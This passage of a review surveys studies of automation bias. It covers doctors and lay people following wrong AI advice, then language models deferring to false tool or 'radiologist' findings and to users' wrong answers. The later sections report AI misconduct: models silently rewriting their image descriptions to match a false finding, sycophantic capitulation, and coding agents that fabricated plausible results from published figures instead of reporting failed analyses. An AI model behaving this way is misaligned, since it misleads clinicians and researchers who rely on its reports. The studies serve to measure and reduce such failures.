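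Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. The gains were similar, with no sign that the advice introduced or worsened a bias.

On the first question, only 12% of the doctors at first chose the right answer, which was to give full-dose aspirin and refer the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% chose low-dose aspirin and a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have had the patient come back in a week. Nobody chose the option that was too aggressive. Some doctors said they felt reassured because the symptoms had passed, and some seem to have missed a subtle abnormality on the ECG.

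GPT-4 could not view images at the time, so the researchers described the ECG to it in words, which pointed out the abnormality that some doctors had missed. They doubt this affected the advice on risk, because the patient would have been in the same risk category without the abnormality.

The advice was right on the question of urgency, so the trial mainly shows that doctors will accept useful corrections. Other trials have used deliberately wrong advice to measure the harm it does. When the researchers repeated the question in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead, the same mistake that 62% of the doctors had made. If the doctors had received that advice, it would have confirmed the error for most of them.

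### Treatment decisions

Diagnosis usually has a right answer, but several treatments may be reasonable for the same patient. Goh's group at Stanford studied treatment decisions in a trial published in Nature Medicine in 2025. The trial used five cases and a scoring guide developed with 25 experts. According to Brodeur and colleagues, who later reused the cases, the median score was 41% for the 46 doctors with GPT-4 and 34% for the 46 without it. Goh and colleagues report that the improvement was statistically significant, but that doctors with GPT-4 did no better than GPT-4 alone.

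The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between unaided doctors and the model closed when doctors could use it.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, ordinary ChatGPT | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Diagnosis, purpose-built system as second opinion | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Diagnosis, purpose-built system first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
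| Treatment, ordinary GPT-4 | 34% | 41% | 42% | 88% |

These shares are rough. The two middle ones would be 47% and 67% if calculated with the 90% that Everett's abstract gives for the model alone. But the last row suggests that doctors do not always need a purpose-built system to benefit from a model.

Xing suggests that doctors in the treatment trial may have unconsciously deferred to GPT-4, since they scored almost the same as the model. Similar averages are weak evidence of this, because a doctor could score 41% either by copying GPT-4's answer or by adding a few of its points to their own. The result does suggest that doctors and GPT-4 together gained little from any knowledge that only the doctors had.

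When Brodeur and colleagues gave the same five cases to o1-preview, its median score was 89%, more than twice GPT-4's. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter by allenlimd responding to the paper, argues that the 55-point gap between the model and unaided doctors cannot be cleanly attributed to the model's superiority. A scoring guide that awards points for each correct item would favour longer answers. The doctors' scores also came from the earlier trial, so the people who graded o1-preview's new answers presumably knew a model had written them.

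Even if such effects produced half of o1-preview's advantage over GPT-4, doctors would have far more to gain from o1-preview's advice than the eight points that separated them from GPT-4. None of these trials gave doctors a model from the o1 series, so they cannot show how much of that advice doctors would accept.

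## People given wrong answers by a language model

The language models in those trials mostly gave good advice, so the results can't show how much bad advice lowers a doctor's accuracy. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested this in Pakistan from June to August 2025 by planting errors in ChatGPT's answers. They report the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

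### Planted errors

The 44 doctors in the trial had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. For each case, they could use their conventional resources and open a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could open ChatGPT's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

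Participants could choose whether to look at the recommendations. About 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors. Three doctors who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Measure | ChatGPT's own advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
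|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors made no difference to the other three, the unadjusted gap in first-choice diagnoses would double to about 29 points on the cases with wrong advice. Doctors would then have been right on about 62% of those cases, partly because some never opened the advice.

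The comparison group also had advice from ChatGPT, but without planted errors. The trial did not test unaided doctors, so the 14-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. If doctors working alone would have scored 84% on these cases, almost the whole gap is harm from the wrong advice. If they would have scored 74%, the wrong advice did almost no harm, and the group that received it mainly missed out on useful help. Dratsch's experiment with mammograms has the same limitation.

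The trial can't show that the training failed, either. Every doctor had taken the course, so nobody knows whether the wrong answers would have harmed untrained doctors' performance more.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested doctors with and without AI help. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. In some consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the others, the assistant still ran but the doctor could not see its output, so the researchers know what it would have suggested.

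Doctors had the right diagnosis among their three answers 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis as their first choice. Doctors who could not see it gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time. Commission errors therefore account for at most 17 percentage points of the 55.8%, and even that difference could be due to chance.

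One likely reason for the overlap is that the assistant's only information came from what was said in the consultation, so if the doctor never asked about a revealing symptom, the assistant had no record of it either. Errors planted by researchers need not resemble the mistakes doctors make on their own, so a smaller share of the errors in Qazi's trial would probably have occurred without the advice. The Spanish study's overall gain should be read with some caution because the assistant's manufacturer is among the authors' affiliations, and because the doctors could not look anything up during a consultation, which made the unaided group weaker than doctors in ordinary practice.

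### Wrong advice from a colleague

The protocol for Qazi's trial, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gives its aim as measuring "the extent and patterns of automation bias". Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute that the result shows automation bias, arguing that wrong information from a colleague would have the same effect. On that view, the trial shows that wrong information misleads doctors, which was already known, and leaves open whether they trust a machine more than they should.

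The objection is right about the design, because a lower score does not show whether the doctor checked the evidence. A careful doctor may compare a plausible recommendation with the case notes, find nothing that clearly contradicts it, and still be wrong.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving doctors the same wrong advice under different names. For each case, researchers would randomly give the doctor no advice, advice labelled as ChatGPT's, or identical advice labelled as an experienced colleague's. Suppose doctors score 75% without advice and 60% with the colleague's wrong advice. If they also score 60% with ChatGPT's, the ChatGPT label has no additional effect. If they score 50%, the label accounts for 10 of the 25 points lost. The experiment would also need to include correct advice, because doctors who follow ChatGPT more when it is wrong may also follow it more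 when it is right.

Using identical wording for both sources would hide a real difference between them, since a chatbot tends to write longer and more polished answers than a busy colleague. A fuller version of the study would vary the style of the advice as well as the name attached to it. It would also record which test results and references each doctor opened after reading the advice, to show whether they had checked it.

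Horowitz and Kahn varied whether advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst in their aircraft experiment, and members of the public did not consistently prefer the algorithm. None of the trials of doctors described here included a similar comparison. Its result would affect the choice of remedy, because if doctors accept a confident recommendation from anyone, warnings about AI address the wrong problem and an independent second opinion would be more useful.

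### A traffic light beside each recommendation

The Lahore group next tested a way to help doctors see which recommendations to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Doctors needed at least 10 hours of training on a language model to take part, according to DecenTrialz's listing of the trial. This time both groups received the errors, and the groups differed in what appeared beside the advice.

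One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw two cues. The general cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), meant to give doctors realistic expectations. The case-specific cue was a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers produced it by averaging ratings from three language models from different families.

*Mitigating Automation Bias* reports that doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three cases with errors, the cues raised scores by about 15 points on each of them. The interval is wide, so the true effect could be small.

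The researchers present the cues as a way to preserve clinical judgement, but the gain may have another explanation. A red light beside a wrong recommendation means that three other models disagree with it, which is new and valuable evidence about the case. A doctor who drops the recommendation for that reason is relying on those models and may not have thought any harder about the patient. The trial also can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light helped, because they were shown together.

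The traffic light's accuracy depends on the models behind it. The method probably does well on planted errors, because a model that would have diagnosed the case correctly has a good chance of detecting the altered answer. But when ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, other models may get the case wrong too. They could then falsely confirm a wrong diagnosis with a green light and a number. Testing this would require collecting ChatGPT's natural errors and counting how often the light was green.

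### Explanations that persuade

Language models can also give reasons for their answers in fluent, confident prose. Sánchez considers it plausible that such prose makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested it directly in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* by showing people the same kind of prediction with and without a written explanation.

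Researchers asked 623 people with no medical background to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An image classifier also classified each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it was right on ten and wrong on two. They randomly assigned each participant to see either only the classifier's prediction and confidence, or the prediction with one of three kinds of explanation. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the text explanations.

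| What people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced the largest gains and the largest losses. People were right about 70% of the time without help, so, like Jabbour's clinicians, they had far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If they were equally accurate on the photographs the classifier got right and those it got wrong, people with written explanations switched to the classifier's answer in about 44% of the cases where this would correct a mistake and 30% of the cases where it would introduce one. With the prediction alone, the figures were about 28%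 and 21%. The explanations therefore raised both rates by roughly half and did little to help people tell good predictions from bad.

Since the classifier was usually right, deferring to it more improved people's accuracy on average. On these figures, people would do better with the written explanation than with the bare prediction unless the classifier was wrong on more than about 42% of photographs. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points, which saved people some needless worry. Half the photographs showed melanomas, so an overall gain of 6 points means people caught only about one percentage point more of the cancers.

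The classifier made the diagnosis, and GPT-4V wrote a justification for it, even when the diagnosis was wrong. In one case, the classifier labelled an unusual but benign mole as melanoma. GPT-4V supported this by pointing out that one half of the mole did not match the other, which is one of the signs doctors look for. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included invented signs. More often, they cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see, and a person without training cannot judge how strongly such a sign supports a diagnosis.

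The quality of the explanation mattered less than one would hope. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the classifier was right, people gained more from poor written explanations than from poor heatmaps or poor sets of similar photographs. When it was wrong, written explanations made people's confidence match their accuracy less closely.

### Why the doctors lost less

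Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, typing up to three possible diagnoses for a skin condition. The study appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, reports that the doctors' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. Xu told MIT IMES, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner".

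The doctors' steadiness is less impressive because they had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so even if they had abandoned every right answer, bad advice could not have lowered their score by more than about 11 points on average. Members of the public started at 70% and lost 21 points. The researchers warn against comparing the two tasks directly.

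The 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors deferred to wrong advice noticeably more, so experience seems to offer some protection. That protection has limits, since doctors also became more deferential when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own view.

Doctors also left much of the AI's help unused. The AI was right on about 79% of the cases, but when doctors used it, about a third of their first diagnoses were right and about 60% of their lists of possible diagnoses contained the right answer. They may have avoided some errors just by rejecting much of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

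### Three kinds of advice for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about written reasoning. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without a language model. The others received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

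| Form of advice | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when right | Followed GPT-4 when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The figures for the ranked list refer to its top diagnosis. The ranges include cases with correct explanations and cases with incorrect ones. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

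The last column only partly supports Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors. Radiologists followed wrong advice far less often with step-by-step reasoning than with a ranked list. But they followed it about as rarely when GPT-4 gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. If reading the reasoning had exposed the errors, radiologists who saw it should have rejected more wrong diagnoses than the single-diagnosis group did.

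The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may come largely from better advice. GPT-4 was wrong on four of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on five when it gave a single diagnosis. When it gave a ranked list, its top diagnosis was wrong on seven. The wrong answers came from partly different cases, and some may have been more tempting than others. Among cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the advantage disappeared, and radiologists scored 95.8% with the ranked list and 94.0% with the reasoning.

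Spitzer and colleagues reply that this restriction removes the cases where the form of advice matters most. They also analyzed all the cases, adjusting for whether GPT-4 was right, and step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead. The question remains open, partly because four wrong cases are too few to learn much about how people handle errors.

The ranked list did poorly even though doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so a radiologist picks from it and stops thinking of alternatives. The list contained the right answer in 16 of the 20 cases, and its top entry was right in 13. In the other three, a radiologist only had to choose a lower entry. Yet radiologists who saw lists usually chose the top entry when it was wrong.

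No radiologist gave a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so "followed" here means only that the final diagnosis matched GPT-4's. As the Spanish consultations showed, some of the radiologists would have reached the same diagnosis without the advice. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, including those who used it.

### Reasoning puzzles and "cognitive surrender"

Outside medicine, people ask chatbots questions they could work out themselves. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School studied what happens when they do, using a reasoning test in which the obvious answer is wrong. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

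Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. A third worked alone, and the rest had a chatbot on the screen that they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions, assigned at random, made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

People opened the chatbot on just over half of questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition or deliberation. They distinguish it from offloading, where a person hands over one step, such as a calculation, and keeps thinking about the rest.

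| Condition | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers four times out of five, but most of those who did would probably have been wrong without it. More than half of the unaided answers were wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answers were ones that tempt people anyway. Having the chatbot available lowered accuracy by 14.3 points on the questions where it was wrong. Participants opened it on 52.8% of those questions, so if it had no effect when they left it closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points where they used it. So of every 80 people who followed a wrong answer, about 27 would otherwise have been right. In the Spanish consultations, the unaided doctors' results similarly suggest that about 30% of the apparent following came from seeing the advice.

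The chatbot helped on balance. It happened to be right about half the time, and the average of 71.0% and 31.5% is 51%, some five points above people working alone. On these figures, it would have had to be wrong on almost two-thirds of the questions before it lowered people's overall accuracy. That result depends on a test where most people do badly alone. Skitka's students were nearly perfect without their aid on the events it got wrong, so its errors could lower their accuracy far more.

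Confidence rose more than accuracy. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it. Chatbot users who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Those who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

It is harder to establish whether people "surrendered", because the experiment recorded their answers but could not measure how much they had thought about them. They rejected 20% of the wrong answers and only 7% of the right ones, so some of them were checking. Someone who reads the chatbot's explanation and agrees because it seems plausible has also used some judgement, even if too little.

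In a second experiment, with 485 people, some had 30 seconds for each question. The time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without the chatbot and from 51.9% to 38.9% with it, nearly the same drop. The limit did not make people more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. They followed them 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. The pathologists in Rosbach's study, by contrast, moved closer to the AI's estimates when they were in a hurry. In a third experiment, people earned money for right answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. Wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered their accuracy.

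### Fewer people answering "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave counted answers as right or wrong. A person can also decline to answer, which in a clinic might mean ordering another test or asking a specialist. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI changes how often people decline.

Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. The researchers chose details that people rarely remember and that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Everyone could decline to answer any question. In some groups, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing.

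| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

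In the first four experiments, people chose whether to ask for the AI's answer. In experiment 4 the answer appeared automatically, as it does with most decision aids, and the effect was about the same.

Among the unpaid participants in experiment 3, wrong answers rose from 40% without AI to 87% with it. Of that 47-point increase, 30 points came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer and 17 from people who would have been right. Measuring only right answers would have missed most of the additional errors.

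Payment made people more careful. They asked for the AI's answer less often and were right more often when they had access to the AI. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI, which cost them money. Based on the figures for experiment 3, paid participants with AI lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without it.

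Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. Participants' confidence ratings allow a simpler explanation, which is that people may have kept the same threshold and believed the AI. In experiment 2, unpaid participants without AI rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and were right 28% of the time. With AI, average confidence was 76 and accuracy was 10%. The payment rule works like the CRASH Lab's scoring, so answering makes sense for anyone more than 50% sure, a level between the two confidence averages. Comparing how often people decline at the same level of confidence, with and without AI, would help to separate the two explanations.

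Some of the missing "I don't know" answers may also have more to do with effort than with doubt. The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as declining to answer, and a participant who would have skipped a question out of boredom could copy the AI's answer instead.

Participants may have had reason to believe the AI, since they never learned which model they were using or how often it was wrong. When the researchers put the same six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest but were often right on the others. Someone used to those models had reason to expect a good answer, which would have been an improvement on "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" responses by as much.

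## Language models given someone else's wrong reading

In most of the experiments so far, a person received a machine's answer. Language models increasingly receive other readers' answers too. A model examining a scan may call a separate image-analysis program, and its user may add a radiologist's opinion or their own. If one of those readings is wrong, the model can abandon a correct answer, as a doctor can.

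When that happens, the model makes the equivalent of a commission error. The behaviour is the same as in people, but the causes may differ. Parasuraman and Manzey attributed automation bias to limited attention, but people also defer to save effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra work. A model has no second task competing for its attention and does not get tired. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, mention the common alternative explanation that developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and these ratings reward agreement over truth.

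### A false finding about a medical image

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested four of Anthropic's Claude models on 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each model first answered from the image alone. The researchers then supplied a finding that was the opposite of the truth and asked again. In one version, the finding came from an image-analysis tool that the model could choose to call. In the other, it was a sentence in the conversation attributed to a radiologist.

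| Model | Right from the image alone | Gave up a right answer after the tool's false finding | Gave up a right answer after the "radiologist's" false finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 15 of 18 (83%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 3 of 15 (20%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | 1 of 13 (8%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |

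Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 mostly kept their answers when the tool was wrong, but all four models usually deferred to the radiologist. Some of the apparent resistance came from not using the tool. Sonnet 5 called it in only eight of its 15 cases and abandoned its answer in three of those.

Opus 5 seems to have ignored the tool. In 16 of 18 cases, it gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was true or false. True findings can therefore have corrected at most two of its five initial wrong answers. In the terms used for people, both of its switching rates were low, which protects against a bad tool's errors but also loses the benefit of a good tool.

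Roy and colleagues do not claim that the models trusted a human more than a machine, because the two versions also differed in how the finding was delivered. The model received the tool's finding as structured data after requesting it, but received the radiologist's as ordinary prose without requesting it. To separate the effect of the source from that of the delivery, researchers would need to paste a machine's finding into the conversation and have the model retrieve a radiologist's report through a tool.

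Deferring to a radiologist can also be sensible. Suppose a model is right on 72% of yes-or-no questions, a radiologist is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the radiologist is right 88% of the time, so the model should usually change its answer. The experiment counted only cases in which the finding attributed to the radiologist was wrong, so a model that always chose the answer more likely to be right would have appeared too easily swayed.

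The models' written explanations are harder to defend. On one image, Opus 5 first described diaphragms with a normal domed shape. After reading the radiologist's supposed finding, it reported overexpanded lungs "with loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour". The pilots in Mosier's study similarly remembered signs of an engine fire that had not been there. The models almost never mentioned that the new finding conflicted with their own earlier reading. A doctor reading only the final explanation would think that the image supported the new finding.

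When the models were told to check automated findings against the image, their error rate after false findings from the tool fell from 83% to 50% for Haiku 4.5, from 43% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 20% to zero for Sonnet 5. None of these reductions was statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests. The study was a small pilot with one company's models, and the researchers stopped at 20 of the 251 questions they had planned to use.

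Roy and colleagues describe Dratsch's mammography experiment as the human version of their own, but the rates aren't comparable because, unlike Dratsch's radiologists, the models answered yes or no, committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and had no experience of the tool's accuracy. Chen's prostate experiment is closer in design, but it used different images, and the wrong advice came from the AI's actual errors.

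Gaube and colleagues (2021) tested whether the source of advice matters to clinicians by giving them advice written by people and labelling some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of the label. This supports the objection to Qazi's trial that wrong advice from a colleague would have done as much harm as wrong advice from ChatGPT. Roy's team expected the source to make no difference to models either, but their experiment changed more than the label, so its result does not show that models and clinicians differ in this respect.

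### A scanning tool's alarms and assurances

*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026), a much larger study, tested whether models treat a tool's warnings and its reassurances alike. It used 916 pairs of C or C++ functions (short pieces of a program). Each pair contained a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four companies judged whether functions were vulnerable, with or without notes from a scanning tool that the researchers built.

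Some of the notes were false. A false assurance was a claim that a missing safety check was present, for example that line 12 tested a value before the program used it, when line 12 contained no such test. A false alarm was a claim that an existing check was missing. A model could refute either kind of claim by reading the code. The table gives results for the four configurations tested first.

| Model | Flawed functions caught, true notes | Flawed functions caught, false assurance | Repaired functions cleared, true notes | Repaired functions cleared, false alarm |
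|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances caused deepseek-chat to miss more flaws and lowered the accuracy of four of the seven models tested later by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly lower any model's accuracy and sometimes raised it. After an alarm, the model looked for the supposedly missing check and usually found it, whereas an assurance gave it a reason to move on. Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

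A false alarm can do little to mislead a model that already calls nearly everything vulnerable, so comparing accuracy alone could make false assurances look more influential than false alarms when they are not. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, a test they specified before running the seven later models. On average, false assurances moved those models' verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them six points away from "vulnerable".

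The losses from false assurances may overstate the harm, because they were measured against true notes, which often contained a correct warning about the flaw. True notes had raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws by about six points compared with no notes, so roughly half of its 11-point loss may reflect the missing warning rather than the false assurance. Qazi's trial had the same problem.

The models could often have caught the false assurances. When the researchers asked deepseek-chat only to check each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. False assurances were still somewhat harder to refute, as it is easier to find a check that exists than to establish that there is none. In 57 pairs that had both kinds of false note, it refuted every false alarm in 48 functions but every false assurance in only 36.

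Taib's radiologists similarly missed cancers that the software had left unmarked. An unmarked area and a false assurance both give the reader a reason to stop searching. Liu and Gao suggest that the models also failed to look, but they inferred this only from the written answers.

Attempts to make the models check more carefully had mixed results. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted a false note did not help.

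Checking the claims in a separate step worked better. The model first verified each note against the code, then judged the function in a second request that showed which notes it had refuted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss of accuracy when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the rise from 78% to 84% was not statistically significant. In the development tests, removing the refuted notes had helped less than showing them as refuted.

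In another strategy, the model judged the function before seeing any notes, then reconsidered after reading them. This did little to counter false assurances, but it was the only strategy that made true notes measurably useful.

### A user who states the wrong answer

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model adopts a user's mistaken view against the evidence. Many tests of sycophancy use general knowledge questions, but Islam and colleagues supplied the evidence as an image: a clock face, a pathology slide, a mathematical figure or a photograph chosen to test for stereotypes. They kept only questions that a model had first answered correctly, then added a wrong answer from the user. The user either stated the answer alone or backed it with a belief, strong confidence, claimed authority or other people's agreement.

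The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer. In the "new question" columns, the user included the claim with the question. In the "after answering" columns, the user challenged an answer the model had just given.

| Model | Simple statement, new question | Simple statement, after answering | Average of all five, new question | Average of all five, after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
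| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79% | 68% | 43% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 60% | 40% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 31% | 40% | 17% | 24% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 67% | 58% | 60% | 54% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 53% | 31% | 37% | 11% |

Some of the right first answers must have been lucky guesses that would have changed on a second attempt anyway, so these rates probably overstate the effect of the user's claim a little. The rates still differ greatly between models. A simple statement persuaded most models more than a claim to authority did. This makes it more plausible that Roy's models gave way because the false finding appeared in the conversation, regardless of who had supposedly made it.

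Claude and Gemini were more likely to give in when they were challenged after answering, but Grok was much less likely to. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that five other models accepted false medical claims nearly three times as often when the user challenged an earlier answer. That study used general medical questions, so the models had no image or patient file to recheck.

The models in the image study wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the pressure changed that reasoning as well as the answers. When Islam and colleagues gave the models back the reasoning the models had written without pressure, 79% of the wrong answers on the mathematical figures became right again. A doctor who reads a model's reasoning to check for sycophancy may therefore find a consistent argument for the wrong answer.

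A patient can also supply the mistaken reading. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) had nine models act as the clinician for a simulated patient who held a false belief about the diagnosis. In one example, Gemma 3 27B ranked the right diagnosis first. After the patient proposed "Vorliera syndrome", a disease the researchers had invented, the model ranked that first instead.

Sometimes the user's request implies the mistake. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models correlations about companies' use of generative AI, all too weak to show cause and effect. The models withheld a causal conclusion in 92% to 100% of answers when prompted for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when prompted for practical advice based on the same figures. A follow-up asking them to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" brought the rate back to between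 71% and 100%. The models could evidently identify the problem, although the follow-up also directed them to it.

### People and models with the same data

Only one of these studies gave people and models the same evidence and the same task. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two AI programs data that 73 research teams had already used to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The programs, Claude Code and Codex, write and run their own analyses, and each did the task 20 times. The research teams and the programs mostly found no clear effect.

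The researchers then told the programs that they believed immigration strongly reduces support. Both programs' average estimates barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Among the human teams, those most opposed to immigration had an average estimate of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams. On this task, people's beliefs seem to have affected their estimates slightly more than the prompt affected the programs' estimates. But the human difference is small, and a researcher's convictions are not equivalent to a sentence in a prompt. In each of the two groups, two of 24 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

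An explicit request for supportive results had a much larger effect on Claude Code. When asked to select the findings that best fitted the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from two. Its estimates barely changed, but it more often omitted a rule for what would count as support, which left it free to choose a conclusion afterwards. Codex went from three supportive conclusions to five, a difference that could be due to chance. The human teams did not receive this instruction, so there is no human rate to compare with Claude Code's. Claude Code's behaviour may also be closer to obedience than to a mistaken belief.

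Overall accuracy can hide this kind of compliance. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), researchers encouraged the same two programs to confirm published results. Claude Code's accuracy stayed at about 94%, and Codex's rose from 62% to 74%. But where an analysis could not be completed, both programs stopped reporting this and used numbers from the published paper to make up plausible results. Marcoccia's participants likewise stopped answering "I don't know" when an AI gave them something to write.

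### Whether an agreeing model can correct its user

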